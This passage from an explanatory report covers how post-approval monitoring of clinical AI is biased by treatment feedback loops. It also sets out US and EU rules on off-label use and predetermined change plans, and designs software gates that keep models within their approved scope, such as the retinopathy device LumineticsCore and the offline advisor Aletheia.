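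Labels can also repeat the software's mistakes if the clinicians who record them have seen its output. If the software detects 40 of 50 lesions, its true sensitivity is 80%. But if radiologists reading alongside it record only four of the ten it missed, the records contain 44 lesions and its sensitivity appears to be 91%. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with models that predict readmission to hospital. Staff may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whom the model rated as high-risk, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

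Their list of biases includes use outside the recommended setting, such as using an inpatient model at an outpatient visit, so a measured fall in accuracy may come entirely from uses outside the authorised scope. The definition of the outcome can also change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, gives as one example the move from one international coding system for diagnoses to the next. Such a move can change the measured accuracy even if the patients and the software stay the same.

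### When treatment prevents the predicted event

The hardest bias to remove arises when alerts lead staff to prevent the events they predict. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, an alert flags 100 as likely to deteriorate. Staff give all 100 an extra treatment, which prevents half of the events that would have occurred among them.

| | Patients | Would deteriorate without the alert | Deteriorate with the alert in use |
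|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 20 |

The apparent positive predictive value falls from 60% to 30% and the apparent sensitivity from 75% (60 of 80) to 60% (30 of 50), although the model's outputs are the same. A much worse model, with only 30 flagged patients heading for deterioration and a treatment that did nothing, would leave identical records, so outcomes alone can't show which of the two cases occurred.

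Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, show how large the distortion can get. They took a published model that predicts deterioration from hospital records and simulated extra treatment for patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. By then the patients with the highest scores tended to be the least likely to deteriorate, because the simulated treatment had rescued them. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital might respond by updating or abandoning a good model. (They first presented this result in a 2025 article with Karandeep Singh, *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*.)

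Alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system cited by Feng and colleagues, led clinicians to order the first antibiotic more often and sooner. How likely clinicians were to engage with an alert depended on their earlier experience with the system, so the bias can change over time even if the model stays the same.

Treatment decisions can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors withhold treatment from 100 patients because a model predicts they will die anyway, and this raises deaths from 40 to 60, the share of its predictions that appear correct rises from 40% to 60%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) argues that hospitals should judge models by their effects on decisions and patients as well as by predictive accuracy.

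### Withholding alerts

The most direct remedy is to hide the alert for a random selection of flagged patients and count how many deteriorate. The hospital needs about 92 such patients to estimate a predictive value of 60% to within ten percentage points. About 55 of them would deteriorate, and in the example above the alert could have prevented 28 of those cases. Ansari and colleagues object that hiding the alert becomes hard to defend once it is part of standard care. Hiding it is easier to defend when there are real doubts about whether it still helps.

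A gentler version randomises treatment with known probabilities that favour the model's recommendation. If one in ten flagged patients is randomly left untreated, each untreated patient counts ten times in the estimate, to represent the nine others who were treated. In simulations of a readmission model, Feng and colleagues found that randomising sped up detection when the change affected treated patients, but slowed it when the change affected untreated patients, because ordinary practice left more patients untreated than randomisation did.

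### Adjusting without an experiment

Hospitals can avoid experiments by monitoring only the patients whom staff did not treat, since treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. Feng and colleagues (2022) show that this is valid for monitoring calibration under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment. This fails if doctors skip treatment for patients who look well in ways the model can't measure. The second condition allows such choices if the bias they cause stays constant. For example, if untreated patients with a predicted risk of 60% always deteriorate 30 percentage points less often than all patients with that prediction would without treatment, a ten-point rise in the whole group's risk still appears as a ten-point rise among the untreated.

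Neither condition helps if nearly all high-risk patients are treated. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change in risk was largest among high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because most of those patients had left the monitored group. When the change was equally large among high-risk and low-risk patients, the doctors' trust in the model made little difference.

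Ansari and colleagues' method estimates the missing outcomes. Let CE be the alert's effect on the overall event rate and P(A) the share of patients it flags. Then

predictive value without treatment effects = observed predictive value − CE / P(A).

In the table above, the alert cut the event rate from 8% to 5%, so CE is −3 points and the corrected predictive value is 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60. A hospital with the alert switched on can't observe the 8%, so it has to estimate CE from the treatment's effect and the increase in the share of patients treated. Here that share rose from 0 to 10%, and treatment lowered those patients' risk by 30 points, which gives the same −3. If the hospital wrongly estimates the treatment's effect at 20 points, the corrected predictive value is 50% instead of 60%. Such an error has little effect in a full intensive care unit, where an alert changes which patients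 get a bed but not how many do.

The corrected figures closely matched the true values in simulations with a million patients, far more than one hospital has. The method also requires a binary outcome, one prediction per patient, a model that influences clinicians only through the alert, and no unmeasured factor that affects both treatment and outcome. No data can confirm the last condition. Adding treatment as a model input does not easily solve the problem, because treated patients are often sicker and the model may estimate that treatment raises the risk.

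The two research groups disagree about negative predictive value because they measure different things. Ansari and colleagues count outcomes under whatever care unflagged patients usually receive, and hold that treatment leaves the value unbiased. In the table, for example, 880 of 900 unflagged patients stay well with or without the alert. Feng and colleagues want to know what would happen if nobody received the treatment. They find that the observed value is too high, because the patients left untreated tend to be those at lowest risk.

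### Paying experts to look again

For a photograph or a scan, the hospital can often get a better label by paying a blinded reader, who doesn't know what the software reported, to examine the original image. This keeps the software's mistakes out of the label. To correct verification bias, the sample has to include patients the software cleared.

When misses are rare, random sampling takes many readings to find even a few. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients have retinopathy, a device with LumineticsCore's trial accuracy would clear about 856 patients, six of them wrongly. Re-reading one cleared patient in ten means 86 readings, which will usually find one miss or none. Targeted labelling focuses on the cases most likely to be mistakes. The clinic might re-read every cleared photograph that scored just below the threshold and one in 20 of the others, then count each miss among the others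 20 times. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every patient has a known chance of selection above zero. But misses with very low scores can be found only in the one-in-20 sample, where a single miss can change the estimate substantially.

Re-reading also cannot establish what would have happened without treatment, however large the budget. An expert can determine whether a photograph shows retinopathy, but not whether a patient who received antibiotics would otherwise have gone into septic shock.

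### Two falls found in old records

Evidence that live monitoring has caught a fall in accuracy seems to be scarce, and the clearest examples come from retrospective studies. Rotalinti and colleagues describe one such study, de Vries and colleagues' evaluation of an AI system for breast screening. A minor software update to the mammography equipment changed the images enough to triple the rate at which the system recalled women, although the system itself had not changed. Counting recalls would have revealed the increase long before any cancer diagnoses arrived. Measuring how many of the extra recalls were mistaken still requires outcomes, and even a confirmed fall in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. In this case, the remedy was to reset the system's decision threshold for the new version of the mammography software.

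The second example is a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Feng and colleagues trained it on records from the University of California, San Francisco, froze it, and replayed later patients through their calibration chart from mid-December 2019. Patients who had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs served as the untreated group. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised its alarm in late 2020, so a live monitor would have taken months to react. They had set the false-alarm rate at 20%, so a single alarm is modest evidence of a real change. They name several possible causes, including a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of operations and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health. A second version of the model, retrained after every ten patients, raised no alarm. Its AUROC was only 0.63, so it ranked individual patients poorly even though its predicted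 risks could match the average outcomes.

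## What an approval limits in law

A model's measured accuracy can fall because clinics use it on patients outside its label. Whether anyone has then broken the law depends on the country and on who made the choice. An American doctor may use LumineticsCore on patients the label excludes, but the manufacturer may not advertise it for them. In the European Union, the hospital will have its own legal duty to follow the instructions.

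### Off-label use in the United States

The US federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses*, reproduced in eCFR, defines a device's intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its label. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, from what salespeople tell customers or from the device's design, and doesn't have to accept the company's own account. The *indications for use* are more specific and name the disease and the patients. LumineticsCore's indications, for example, exclude people diagnosed with retinopathy.

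A company that advertised the product for people with diagnosed retinopathy would be selling it for a use the FDA has not reviewed. The FDA could have the product seized or ask a court for an injunction.

Clinicians have much more freedom. Under the U.S. Code section *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in federal device law limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. Doctors call this off-label use. A doctor who does it carelessly may still have to answer to a court or a state medical board, since the states regulate medical practice, as Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* explains.

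The same section does not limit the FDA's power over sale, distribution and labelling, and its last sentence, as it appears in the U.S. Code, preserves the ban on promoting unapproved uses. Another part of the statute lets the FDA restrict a device to trained users or certain facilities if the agency finds that safe and effective use requires it. Clinicians still have wide freedom, but a device may never reach a clinic that the FDA has excluded from its distribution.

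For years it was unclear whether a manufacturer's knowledge of off-label use could show that it intended that use. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) describes how the FDA kept a provision about such knowledge in its 2017 rule, then proposed a new rule in 2020. Under the final version of 2021, knowing that clinicians use an authorised device in an unapproved way is not enough on its own to prove that the company intends that use. A manufacturer that logs photographs of excluded patients therefore does not acquire a new intended use just by keeping the log. If its salespeople used the log to find customers, however, the FDA could treat that as evidence of intent.

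The law protects the clinician's choice from federal device rules, but it doesn't require a manufacturer to make software that works off-label. A company could design LumineticsCore not to run for any patient with an earlier diagnosis, and the doctor would be free to use something else.

### The hospital's duties in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a device's *intended purpose* is the use the manufacturer gives in its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Manufacturers may not suggest uses beyond the purpose for which the device passed its assessment, and a distributor that changes the purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The MDR largely leaves a clinician's off-label use to national law.

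The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for *deployers*, the organisations or professionals who use an AI system in their work. The duties in Article 26 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Medical software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. For medical devices, the duties are due to start in August 2028.

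| What the deployer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions | Throughout use |
| Ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose | To the extent that it controls the input data |
| Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and inform the provider where relevant | Throughout use |
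| Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities | When it has reason to think that use according to the instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk |
| Report a serious incident | Immediately after identifying one |

An eye clinic controls most of its input data, because its own staff choose the patients and take the photographs. A hospital whose supplier collects scans automatically from an archive, under the supplier's settings, has less control and therefore a lighter duty. The duty to suspend applies only to risks from *following* the instructions. A clinic using the wrong camera would already have broken the duty in the first row. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

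It isn't clear whether Article 26 rules out off-label use that a doctor has good medical reasons for. The duty to follow the instructions has no exception for clinical judgement, which suggests that a European hospital will have less freedom than an American one. But the Act leaves other duties under national law in place, including a doctor's duty to the patient, and no court has yet had to reconcile those duties with Article 26.

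### Approving a change before it happens

A label can become out of date when the manufacturer retrains the model or wants to support a new camera. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets the FDA approve such changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published guidance on PCCPs for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

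The plan is optional. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version, which explains them at length:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. It says whether people or software will make the change, and whether it will apply to every device or only at some sites.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance and tell users what has changed.
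- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

If a change is in the description and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, the new version can go to clinics without another submission. If the change fails its tests, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out of the product, unless the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan.

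One of the FDA's examples is a monitor that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive care patients. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, and the plan allows a new version only if sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original sensitivity was 90% and the margin is three percentage points. If each version were compared only with the one before it, four updates could each lose three points and leave sensitivity at 78%. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA therefore asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version.

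A manufacturer that departs from the protocol may need a new submission, even for a change the FDA has approved. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It therefore needs a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break the law.

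### Whether a plan can add patients

In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, MiRa Jacobs of the FDA said that every planned change must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, within its indications. According to the 2024 text of the guidance, this is because the FDA thinks it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective after most changes to its indications. Her colleague Jessica Paulsen told RAPS, in *FDA official discusses use cases, limits*, that some companies "shoot for the moon and go a little too big" by trying to change the intended use.

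A plan can cover a subpopulation within the patients a product is already indicated for. LumineticsCore's label includes Asian patients, for instance, but its trial had very few. A plan could let the manufacturer retrain the model once it had enough photographs from these patients, and then tell clinics how well the new version performs for this group. It would not normally let the manufacturer add ten-year-olds, who are outside the indicated population. In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of a cancer-imaging product needs a new submission to use a model with data from patients outside the intended population.

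Equipment is the main exception, because a plan may add compatible devices. In the FDA's example of software that analyses skin lesions, the manufacturer uses its plan to add two smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It needs a new submission to add a thermographic camera, which the plan doesn't mention, or to offer a version for patients to use themselves. In principle, a plan could allow LumineticsCore, which is restricted to one camera, to use others without another FDA review.

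These plans govern changes to the product, not shifts in a clinic's patients. The FDA lists observed drift as a possible trigger for retraining, so a detector could start a planned update. But if the apparent drift came from patients who were never within the authorised scope, the manufacturer would be retraining its model to suit uses it isn't allowed to promote.

Plans also depend on being able to describe a change precisely. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI for mental health, Gioia Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific planned changes can be with that technology and what limits automatic updates would need.

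Article 43(4) of the AI Act works in a similar way. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Article itself has no equivalent of the FDA's detailed recommendations about protocols and pass marks. The MDR's rules on changes still apply, so an update that needs no new assessment under the AI Act may still need a notified body's approval as a change to a medical device.

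### Software with no approval to limit

Some clinical software has no authorised scope in the United States because it isn't legally a device. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's latest guidance, explains that the exclusion depends on four statutory criteria. The software must

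- not analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a diagnostic test;
- display or analyse medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines;
- support or make recommendations to a health professional;
- let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

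LumineticsCore fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs. A program that reads a patient's written record, suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind its suggestion might meet all four. It would fail the fourth if it did not show the reasons for its suggestion, and the third if it advised patients directly. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software that advises patients.

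That guidance, issued on 6 January 2026, replaced a stricter version from 2022. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software just because it offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were arguably not in the statute. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the text doesn't specifically mention AI, and that the FDA unusually made these changes without asking for public comment.

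A hospital that buys excluded software gets no FDA-reviewed list of suitable patients, so it has to write its own or rely on the supplier's. The model can still be used on patients unlike those in its training data, or become less accurate. The fourth criterion offers some protection, but only if clinicians have the time and knowledge to review the reasons given for each recommendation. In the EU, the antibiotic program would probably count as a medical device, because it provides information for treatment decisions.

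### The dispute over narrower approvals

A product can be accurate in one hospital and inaccurate in another even when both follow its label. In their 2023 article *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Alexey Youssef, Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed that each hospital address this by testing a model on its own patients before using it, and that it keep repeating the test. Sara Gerke, Boris Babic and colleagues had argued in a 2020 paper, which the FDA's 2024 guidance cites, that regulators should look at the whole system in which software operates, including its users, and not only at the product.

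Site-specific authorisation would make local testing a legal condition, so an approval would cover a hospital only after the product had passed there. The argument for this is that approval would then match the evidence, even in a hospital that mostly serves a group for which the product works badly. The closest case in the FDA's guidance is the ventilator example, in which the manufacturer installs a retrained model only at the sites where it applies. Even there, the FDA gives one approval for a product that varies between sites, rather than deciding separately about each hospital.

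A single local test would soon be out of date, however, so Youssef and colleagues want the tests repeated. The mammography update described in the previous section, for example, would have made a certificate from the month before misleading.

Others propose licensing clinical AI, drawing on the way states license doctors. Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and colleagues argue for this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), partly because a system that can do many clinical tasks fits poorly into device rules built around a stated use. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 goes further in one respect, by letting AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if a state authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology.

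Licensing software wouldn't necessarily narrow its scope. An American medical licence doesn't usually confine a doctor to one specialty. Hospitals set narrower limits by deciding which procedures each doctor may perform there. Software with an equally general licence could have a much wider scope than LumineticsCore has now. The hospital's list of permitted procedures is a better model for anyone who wants approval to follow evidence, but hospitals can already restrict software this way without a new law.

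Site-specific approval would burden small clinics most. Suppose a clinic had to show that a device's sensitivity was above 80% when it was really 90%. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it would need about 83 patients with the disease, by the approximate calculation in the previous section with the two sensitivities exchanged. If 5% of patients have the disease and the clinic screens five people a day, finding the 83 would take about 16 months, and the clinic couldn't rely on the device during that time.

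Richer hospitals would find local testing easier. Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done local tests. The evidence behind the products is also uneven. W. Nicholson Price argued in a 2019 article, *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, that the law encourages developers to train medical AI in well-resourced places such as academic medical centres. If regulators strictly limited approvals to the settings covered by that evidence, poorer clinics would be the first to lose access, even though some have no specialist to replace the software.

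Congress has protected off-label use by statute, which leaves room for clinical judgement. A doctor may have a good reason to use a device on a patient who would have been excluded from its trial, especially if the alternative is no test. That argument is weaker for software like LumineticsCore, which gives its result without a doctor reading the photographs. The operator may have no way of knowing that a patient's earlier diagnosis makes the result less reliable.

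The objections about cost and access are much stronger against local accuracy tests than against limits on equipment. A manufacturer can test a camera once for every clinic that uses it, and a clinic can identify its camera from the name on the case. Finding out whether a model works equally well for a small group of local patients may take years. If regulators required each clinic to prove this before first use, those patients would often have to go without the model.

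## Turning an approval's limits into software checks

A scope check tests each use of a model against its authorised scope, and it is only as reliable as the facts available for each limit. The LumineticsCore label, for example, sets limits on the camera used and on the patient's past diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff can read the camera's name on its case, and software can usually read it from text stored with each photograph. It is much harder to find out whether an eye specialist once diagnosed the patient with retinopathy.

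### Records, photographs and what neither contains

Software can check some of the conditions on Digital Diagnostics' label against records and infer from the photograph whether others are met, but it may have no evidence about the rest. The table gives one way to check the main conditions. The fallback applies when a patient fails a check or the answer is missing.

| Kind | Condition | Check | What can go wrong | Fallback |
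|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read from records | Aged 22 or over | Compare date of birth with today's date | Staff have opened another patient's record | Confirm with the patient; refer anyone younger |
| | Diagnosed diabetes | Look for the diagnosis | Only another clinic has it on file | A doctor confirms it first |
| | Topcon NW400 | Read the camera model stored with the photograph | The field is blank or wrong | Retake with an NW400, or refer |
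| Inferred from the photograph | Good quality | Score focus and exposure | The eye itself may prevent a clear picture | Retake, dilate the pupils, then refer |
| | Colour picture of a retina | Classifier trained on likely mistakes, plus an OOD score | An unforeseen kind of wrong picture gets through | Retake |
| Possibly invisible | No earlier retinopathy diagnosis | Search the record, then ask the patient | Nobody recorded it and the patient doesn't know | Refer if in doubt |
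| | No blurred vision or floaters | Ask the patient | The patient doesn't mention them | Refer at once |
| | Test is for retinopathy only | Ask why the clinician wants it | The clinician gives the expected answer | Print the limits on the result |

Medical images often come in DICOM, a standard format with fields for the patient's date of birth and the camera's make and model. Staff need not type all of this. Topcon Healthcare Solutions' *Harmony DICOM Conformance Statement* (2019) describes a module that reads information from the hospital's system through a DICOM worklist, a list of patients due for examination.

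Checking a photograph against the technical requirements can't replace checking the camera field, because a camera missing from the label could also meet those requirements. According to Innolitics, version 2.3 of the software takes 45-degree colour photographs with at least 22 pixels per degree, or 990 pixels across. OOD scores are unreliable at recognising new equipment, though one might serve as a second check.

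LumineticsCore already checks image quality and tells the operator how to improve a failed set of pictures. Sometimes a set fails because of the patient's eye rather than the operator's technique. In a repeatability study described in the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 24 people were imaged ten times each. Five of the 240 sets failed the quality check, and all five came from the same person. The label warns that a patient who still has no result after dilation may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, so the last fallback has to be a referral.

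Software can easily check for an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy if the clinic's own record contains it. If a specialist elsewhere made the diagnosis, the field may be blank, as it is for a patient who has never had retinopathy. Software that treats a blank as "no" will then pass a patient whom the approval excludes.

The clinician's purpose is even harder to check, because the misuse can happen after the software has finished running. According to its label, LumineticsCore doesn't screen for glaucoma. A clinician could order the test for a permitted reason and then take "not detected" to mean that the patient's eyes are healthy. That goes outside the label, but the software can't detect it.

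### A gate in two parts

A gate is a set of scope checks that a case must pass before the model runs. For this label, some of the checks have to happen before the retina is photographed, because the label excludes people for whom the photography itself is unsuitable. These are people who are hypersensitive to light, take drugs that cause photosensitivity or have recently had photodynamic therapy (treatment with a light-activated drug).

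```
def before_photos(visit):
    if is_suspended(visit.clinic, visit.camera):
        return REFER
    for rule in label.patient_rules:         # age, diabetes, symptoms ...
        answer = rule.look_up(visit.record)  # MET, BREACHED or UNKNOWN
        if answer == UNKNOWN:
            answer = rule.ask(visit.patient)
        if answer != MET:
            log(visit, rule, answer)
            return rule.fallback
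    return TAKE_PHOTOS

def before_prediction(visit, photos):
    if photos.camera_model not in label.cameras:
        log(visit, "camera", photos.camera_model)
        return BLOCK
    if not all_colour_retinas(photos):
        return RETAKE
    if quality(photos) < minimum_quality:
        if visit.retakes < 2: return RETAKE
        if visit.retakes < 5: return DILATE_AND_RETAKE
        return REFER
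    log(visit, label.version, photos.camera_software)
    return model.predict(photos)
```

The most important detail is the third answer, UNKNOWN. A blank field leads to a question, and a patient whose answer is still unknown gets the fallback. (A blank camera field fails too, since a blank isn't on the list of cameras.)

The limits on retakes follow the original trial. About 65% of participants completed the imaging protocol on the first attempt, and another 12% after one or two retries. The remaining 23.6% needed three to five retries. The same percentage needed drops to dilate their pupils, which suggests that operators tried three times without drops and then used them. A gate that allowed only three attempts would have excluded nearly a quarter of participants.

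The model runs last because a result is hard to ignore once someone has seen it, even with a warning. The gate also logs which version of the label it applied, because without that record nobody could later work out whether a patient was within the authorised scope on the day.

### Who can override it

Blocking every doubtful case would be simple but wasteful. A gate can respond in at least five ways, and someone has to decide in advance who may overrule each response. The table shows one reasonable arrangement.

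| Response | Suitable case | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Block: the model doesn't run | A patient aged 17, or a photograph from the wrong camera | Nobody at the clinic |
| Abstain: a person takes over the case | Poor photographs, or a fact that nobody can establish | Nobody can force a result, but the operator can retake the pictures or supply the fact |
| Warn: the model runs and the result carries a caution | A 90-year-old, whom the label covers but who is older than anyone in the trial | The clinician |
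| Allow with a recorded reason | A doctor who knows about the limit and has a medical reason to go beyond it | A named doctor, whose reasons a colleague reviews |
| Suspend the service | Repeated breaches, or a fault that affects every patient | The clinic's safety lead and the manufacturer, once they have fixed the cause |

The argument for blocking use outside the approved scope is that developers rarely have test results for it. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, therefore assume that every output there is a failure. That is probably too pessimistic for a patient who is one month short of a minimum age of 22. Still, a fixed age limit is easy to explain and audit, and a clinic that makes exceptions needs someone qualified to judge them.

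The operator is usually the wrong person to do that. Operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. An override for medical reasons should come from a doctor, and American law generally lets doctors use a device off-label. But the manufacturer has reason to be wary of offering an override, because the FDA might treat a button marked "use for a patient with diagnosed retinopathy" as evidence of a new intended use. In Europe, hospitals will have a duty to follow the instructions, which leaves less room for such a button.

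The threshold for suspending a service needs to account for how many patients it screens. Suppose 2% of visits breach a condition through honest mistakes, and the gate suspends a service after three breaches in a week. It would suspend a clinic that screens 25 people a week in about 1% of weeks, and a service that screens 250 in about 88%. A rule based on the breach rate would avoid this. Suspending one camera or one site is also better than suspending everything, because suspension also takes the test away from patients the label covers.

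### Clinical Harness

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a gate of this kind between a hospital's AI tools and everything that calls on them, including AI agents. Each tool has a card in a central registry that lists its intended use, patients, contraindications, version, units, validation evidence and known failures. The harness blocks calls to unregistered tools and calls outside the scope on a tool's card.

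One of their examples is a model that estimates bone density from CT scans taken for other reasons. Its card excludes scans with severe artefacts, metal hardware that hides the vertebrae, or scanner settings outside the validated range. The harness can check the settings in the scan's metadata and withhold the result if they fall outside that range.

Xu and colleagues require every guardrail to have a defined trigger, response, owner and entry in the audit log. For a camera limit, the trigger might be a photograph whose header names a Canon camera, and the response might be to block it. The owner might be the clinic's head of imaging, and the log would record the user, the time and a fingerprint of the file. Naming an owner helps because a rule that nobody owns will probably stay in place after the label changes.

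Two tools may each be valid alone but assume different patients or units, so that feeding one's output into the other produces an unsafe recommendation. A gate on a single product would miss this, so Xu and colleagues also want compatibility checks and separate validation evidence for each combination. They would treat a change to a model, prompt or rule as a new version, and trace which other tools depend on it before release.

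All of this is a design, with no code or data, and Xu and colleagues describe the nine osteoporosis tools in their example as a specification. After validating each tool separately, they would run a silent trial, in which the harness records what it would have blocked without affecting care. That would be a sensible first test of the harness, because it would show how often the necessary metadata are present. The harness can refuse an off-label call only if the call includes the information that makes it off-label. If a card lists "earlier retinopathy" as a contraindication but the patient's record is blank, the harness can't apply that restriction.

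### Aletheia's refusals

By contrast, *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes working software. Its language model runs offline on an ordinary laptop and suggests diagnoses and tests to health workers in East Africa. The model is meant to advise, not prescribe, so a request for a drug dose is outside its scope. A wrong dose for a newborn is among the worst mistakes it could make.

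Aletheia screens the clinician's text in ordinary code before it builds a prompt or starts the model, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to refuse. The screen refuses requests for prescriptions and for any dose, including children's or weight-based doses, doses of controlled or sedative drugs, and lethal doses. It refuses only when the text contains both wording that marks a request and separate wording that marks a hazard. If it checked only for hazards, it would reject a legitimate history that mentions an antibiotic the patient has already received.

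Aletheia can also reuse stored answers from similar past cases. The screen runs before that search too, so reusing an old answer can't bypass it.

Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a refusal in code is repeatable, easy to audit and unaffected by retraining or replacing the model. They are right, and this makes such a refusal much easier to show to a regulator. But the screen also repeats its mistakes, so a request whose wording it doesn't recognise will get through every time.

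In the published test, the screen correctly refused nine of 21 held-out probes and correctly passed the other twelve. This is encouraging but very little evidence. A screen that missed 28% of dosing requests would still catch all nine about one time in 20, and one that wrongly refused 22% of proper entries would pass all twelve about as often. The nine requests were also spread over five categories, an average of fewer than two each. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of dosing requests get through, the team would need to test about 300 of them without a miss. Ideally, people who don't know the rules would write these requests and include misspellings and local abbreviations.

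The screen checks only the question, so by itself it wouldn't stop the model from giving a dose the user didn't ask for. This is worth testing because the model's training included suggestions for immediate treatment. Two of the team run the company that intends to sell Aletheia, which is another reason for an independent test.

### Training a model to fail elsewhere

Clinical Harness and Aletheia both control access to the model without changing it, whereas non-transferable learning builds the limit into the model itself. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to do well on authorised data and badly on everything else, which they call "applicability authorization". Their main aim is to protect a company's property by preventing customers who have paid for a model from running it on any data they choose, as they normally can.

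In outline, training minimises

L = L_S − min(β, α × L_A × D).

L_S is the model's error on authorised data and L_A is its error on other data. D is a capped measure of the distance between the model's features for the two kinds of data, based on the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. The minus sign rewards the model for mistakes on unauthorised data. The cap β (set at 1, with α at 0.1) limits that reward, since training might otherwise sacrifice accuracy on authorised data to make ever larger mistakes on the rest. Including D makes the earlier layers treat the two kinds of data differently. If only the last layer did so, a little retraining could undo the restriction.

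When the developer has no unauthorised data, a second network generates substitutes by varying the authorised pictures. This works only to the extent that the substitutes resemble the inputs the model later receives.

In the original experiments, an ordinary model trained on one collection of handwritten digits scored 97% on another. After non-transferable training, it scored about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on the collection it was trained on fell only from 91% to 89%. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a faint pattern to authorised pictures and trained models to work only when the pattern was there. Accuracy was between 89% and 99% on authorised digits and averaged 9% to 19% on unauthorised ones, although it reached 43% on one unauthorised set. Their other experiments used pictures of everyday objects, and none used medical images.

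Later work found the method less reliable. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) compared five versions of it on nine image collections. Average accuracy on authorised data fell from 83% with ordinary training to between 70% and 79%. The loss was much larger on some complex collections, and on one the original method cut authorised accuracy from 46% to 8%. They also found that further training on a modest amount of data could often restore much of the accuracy the method had removed, and they regard making the restriction last as an open problem.

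Even when the method works, a model used outside its domain still gives an answer, and a wrong "not detected" looks the same as a correct one. That may suit a company trying to make a stolen copy worthless, but it could harm a patient whose clinic has accidentally used the wrong camera. A gate would alert the clinic to the mistake. The restriction also has to depend on something in the picture. A hidden pattern could show that a photograph came through approved camera software, but it would give no information about an earlier diagnosis. LumineticsCore runs on the manufacturer's server, where clinics can't alter it, so an ordinary gate would enforce the limits with less risk.

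### Bad data, new cameras and ignored warnings

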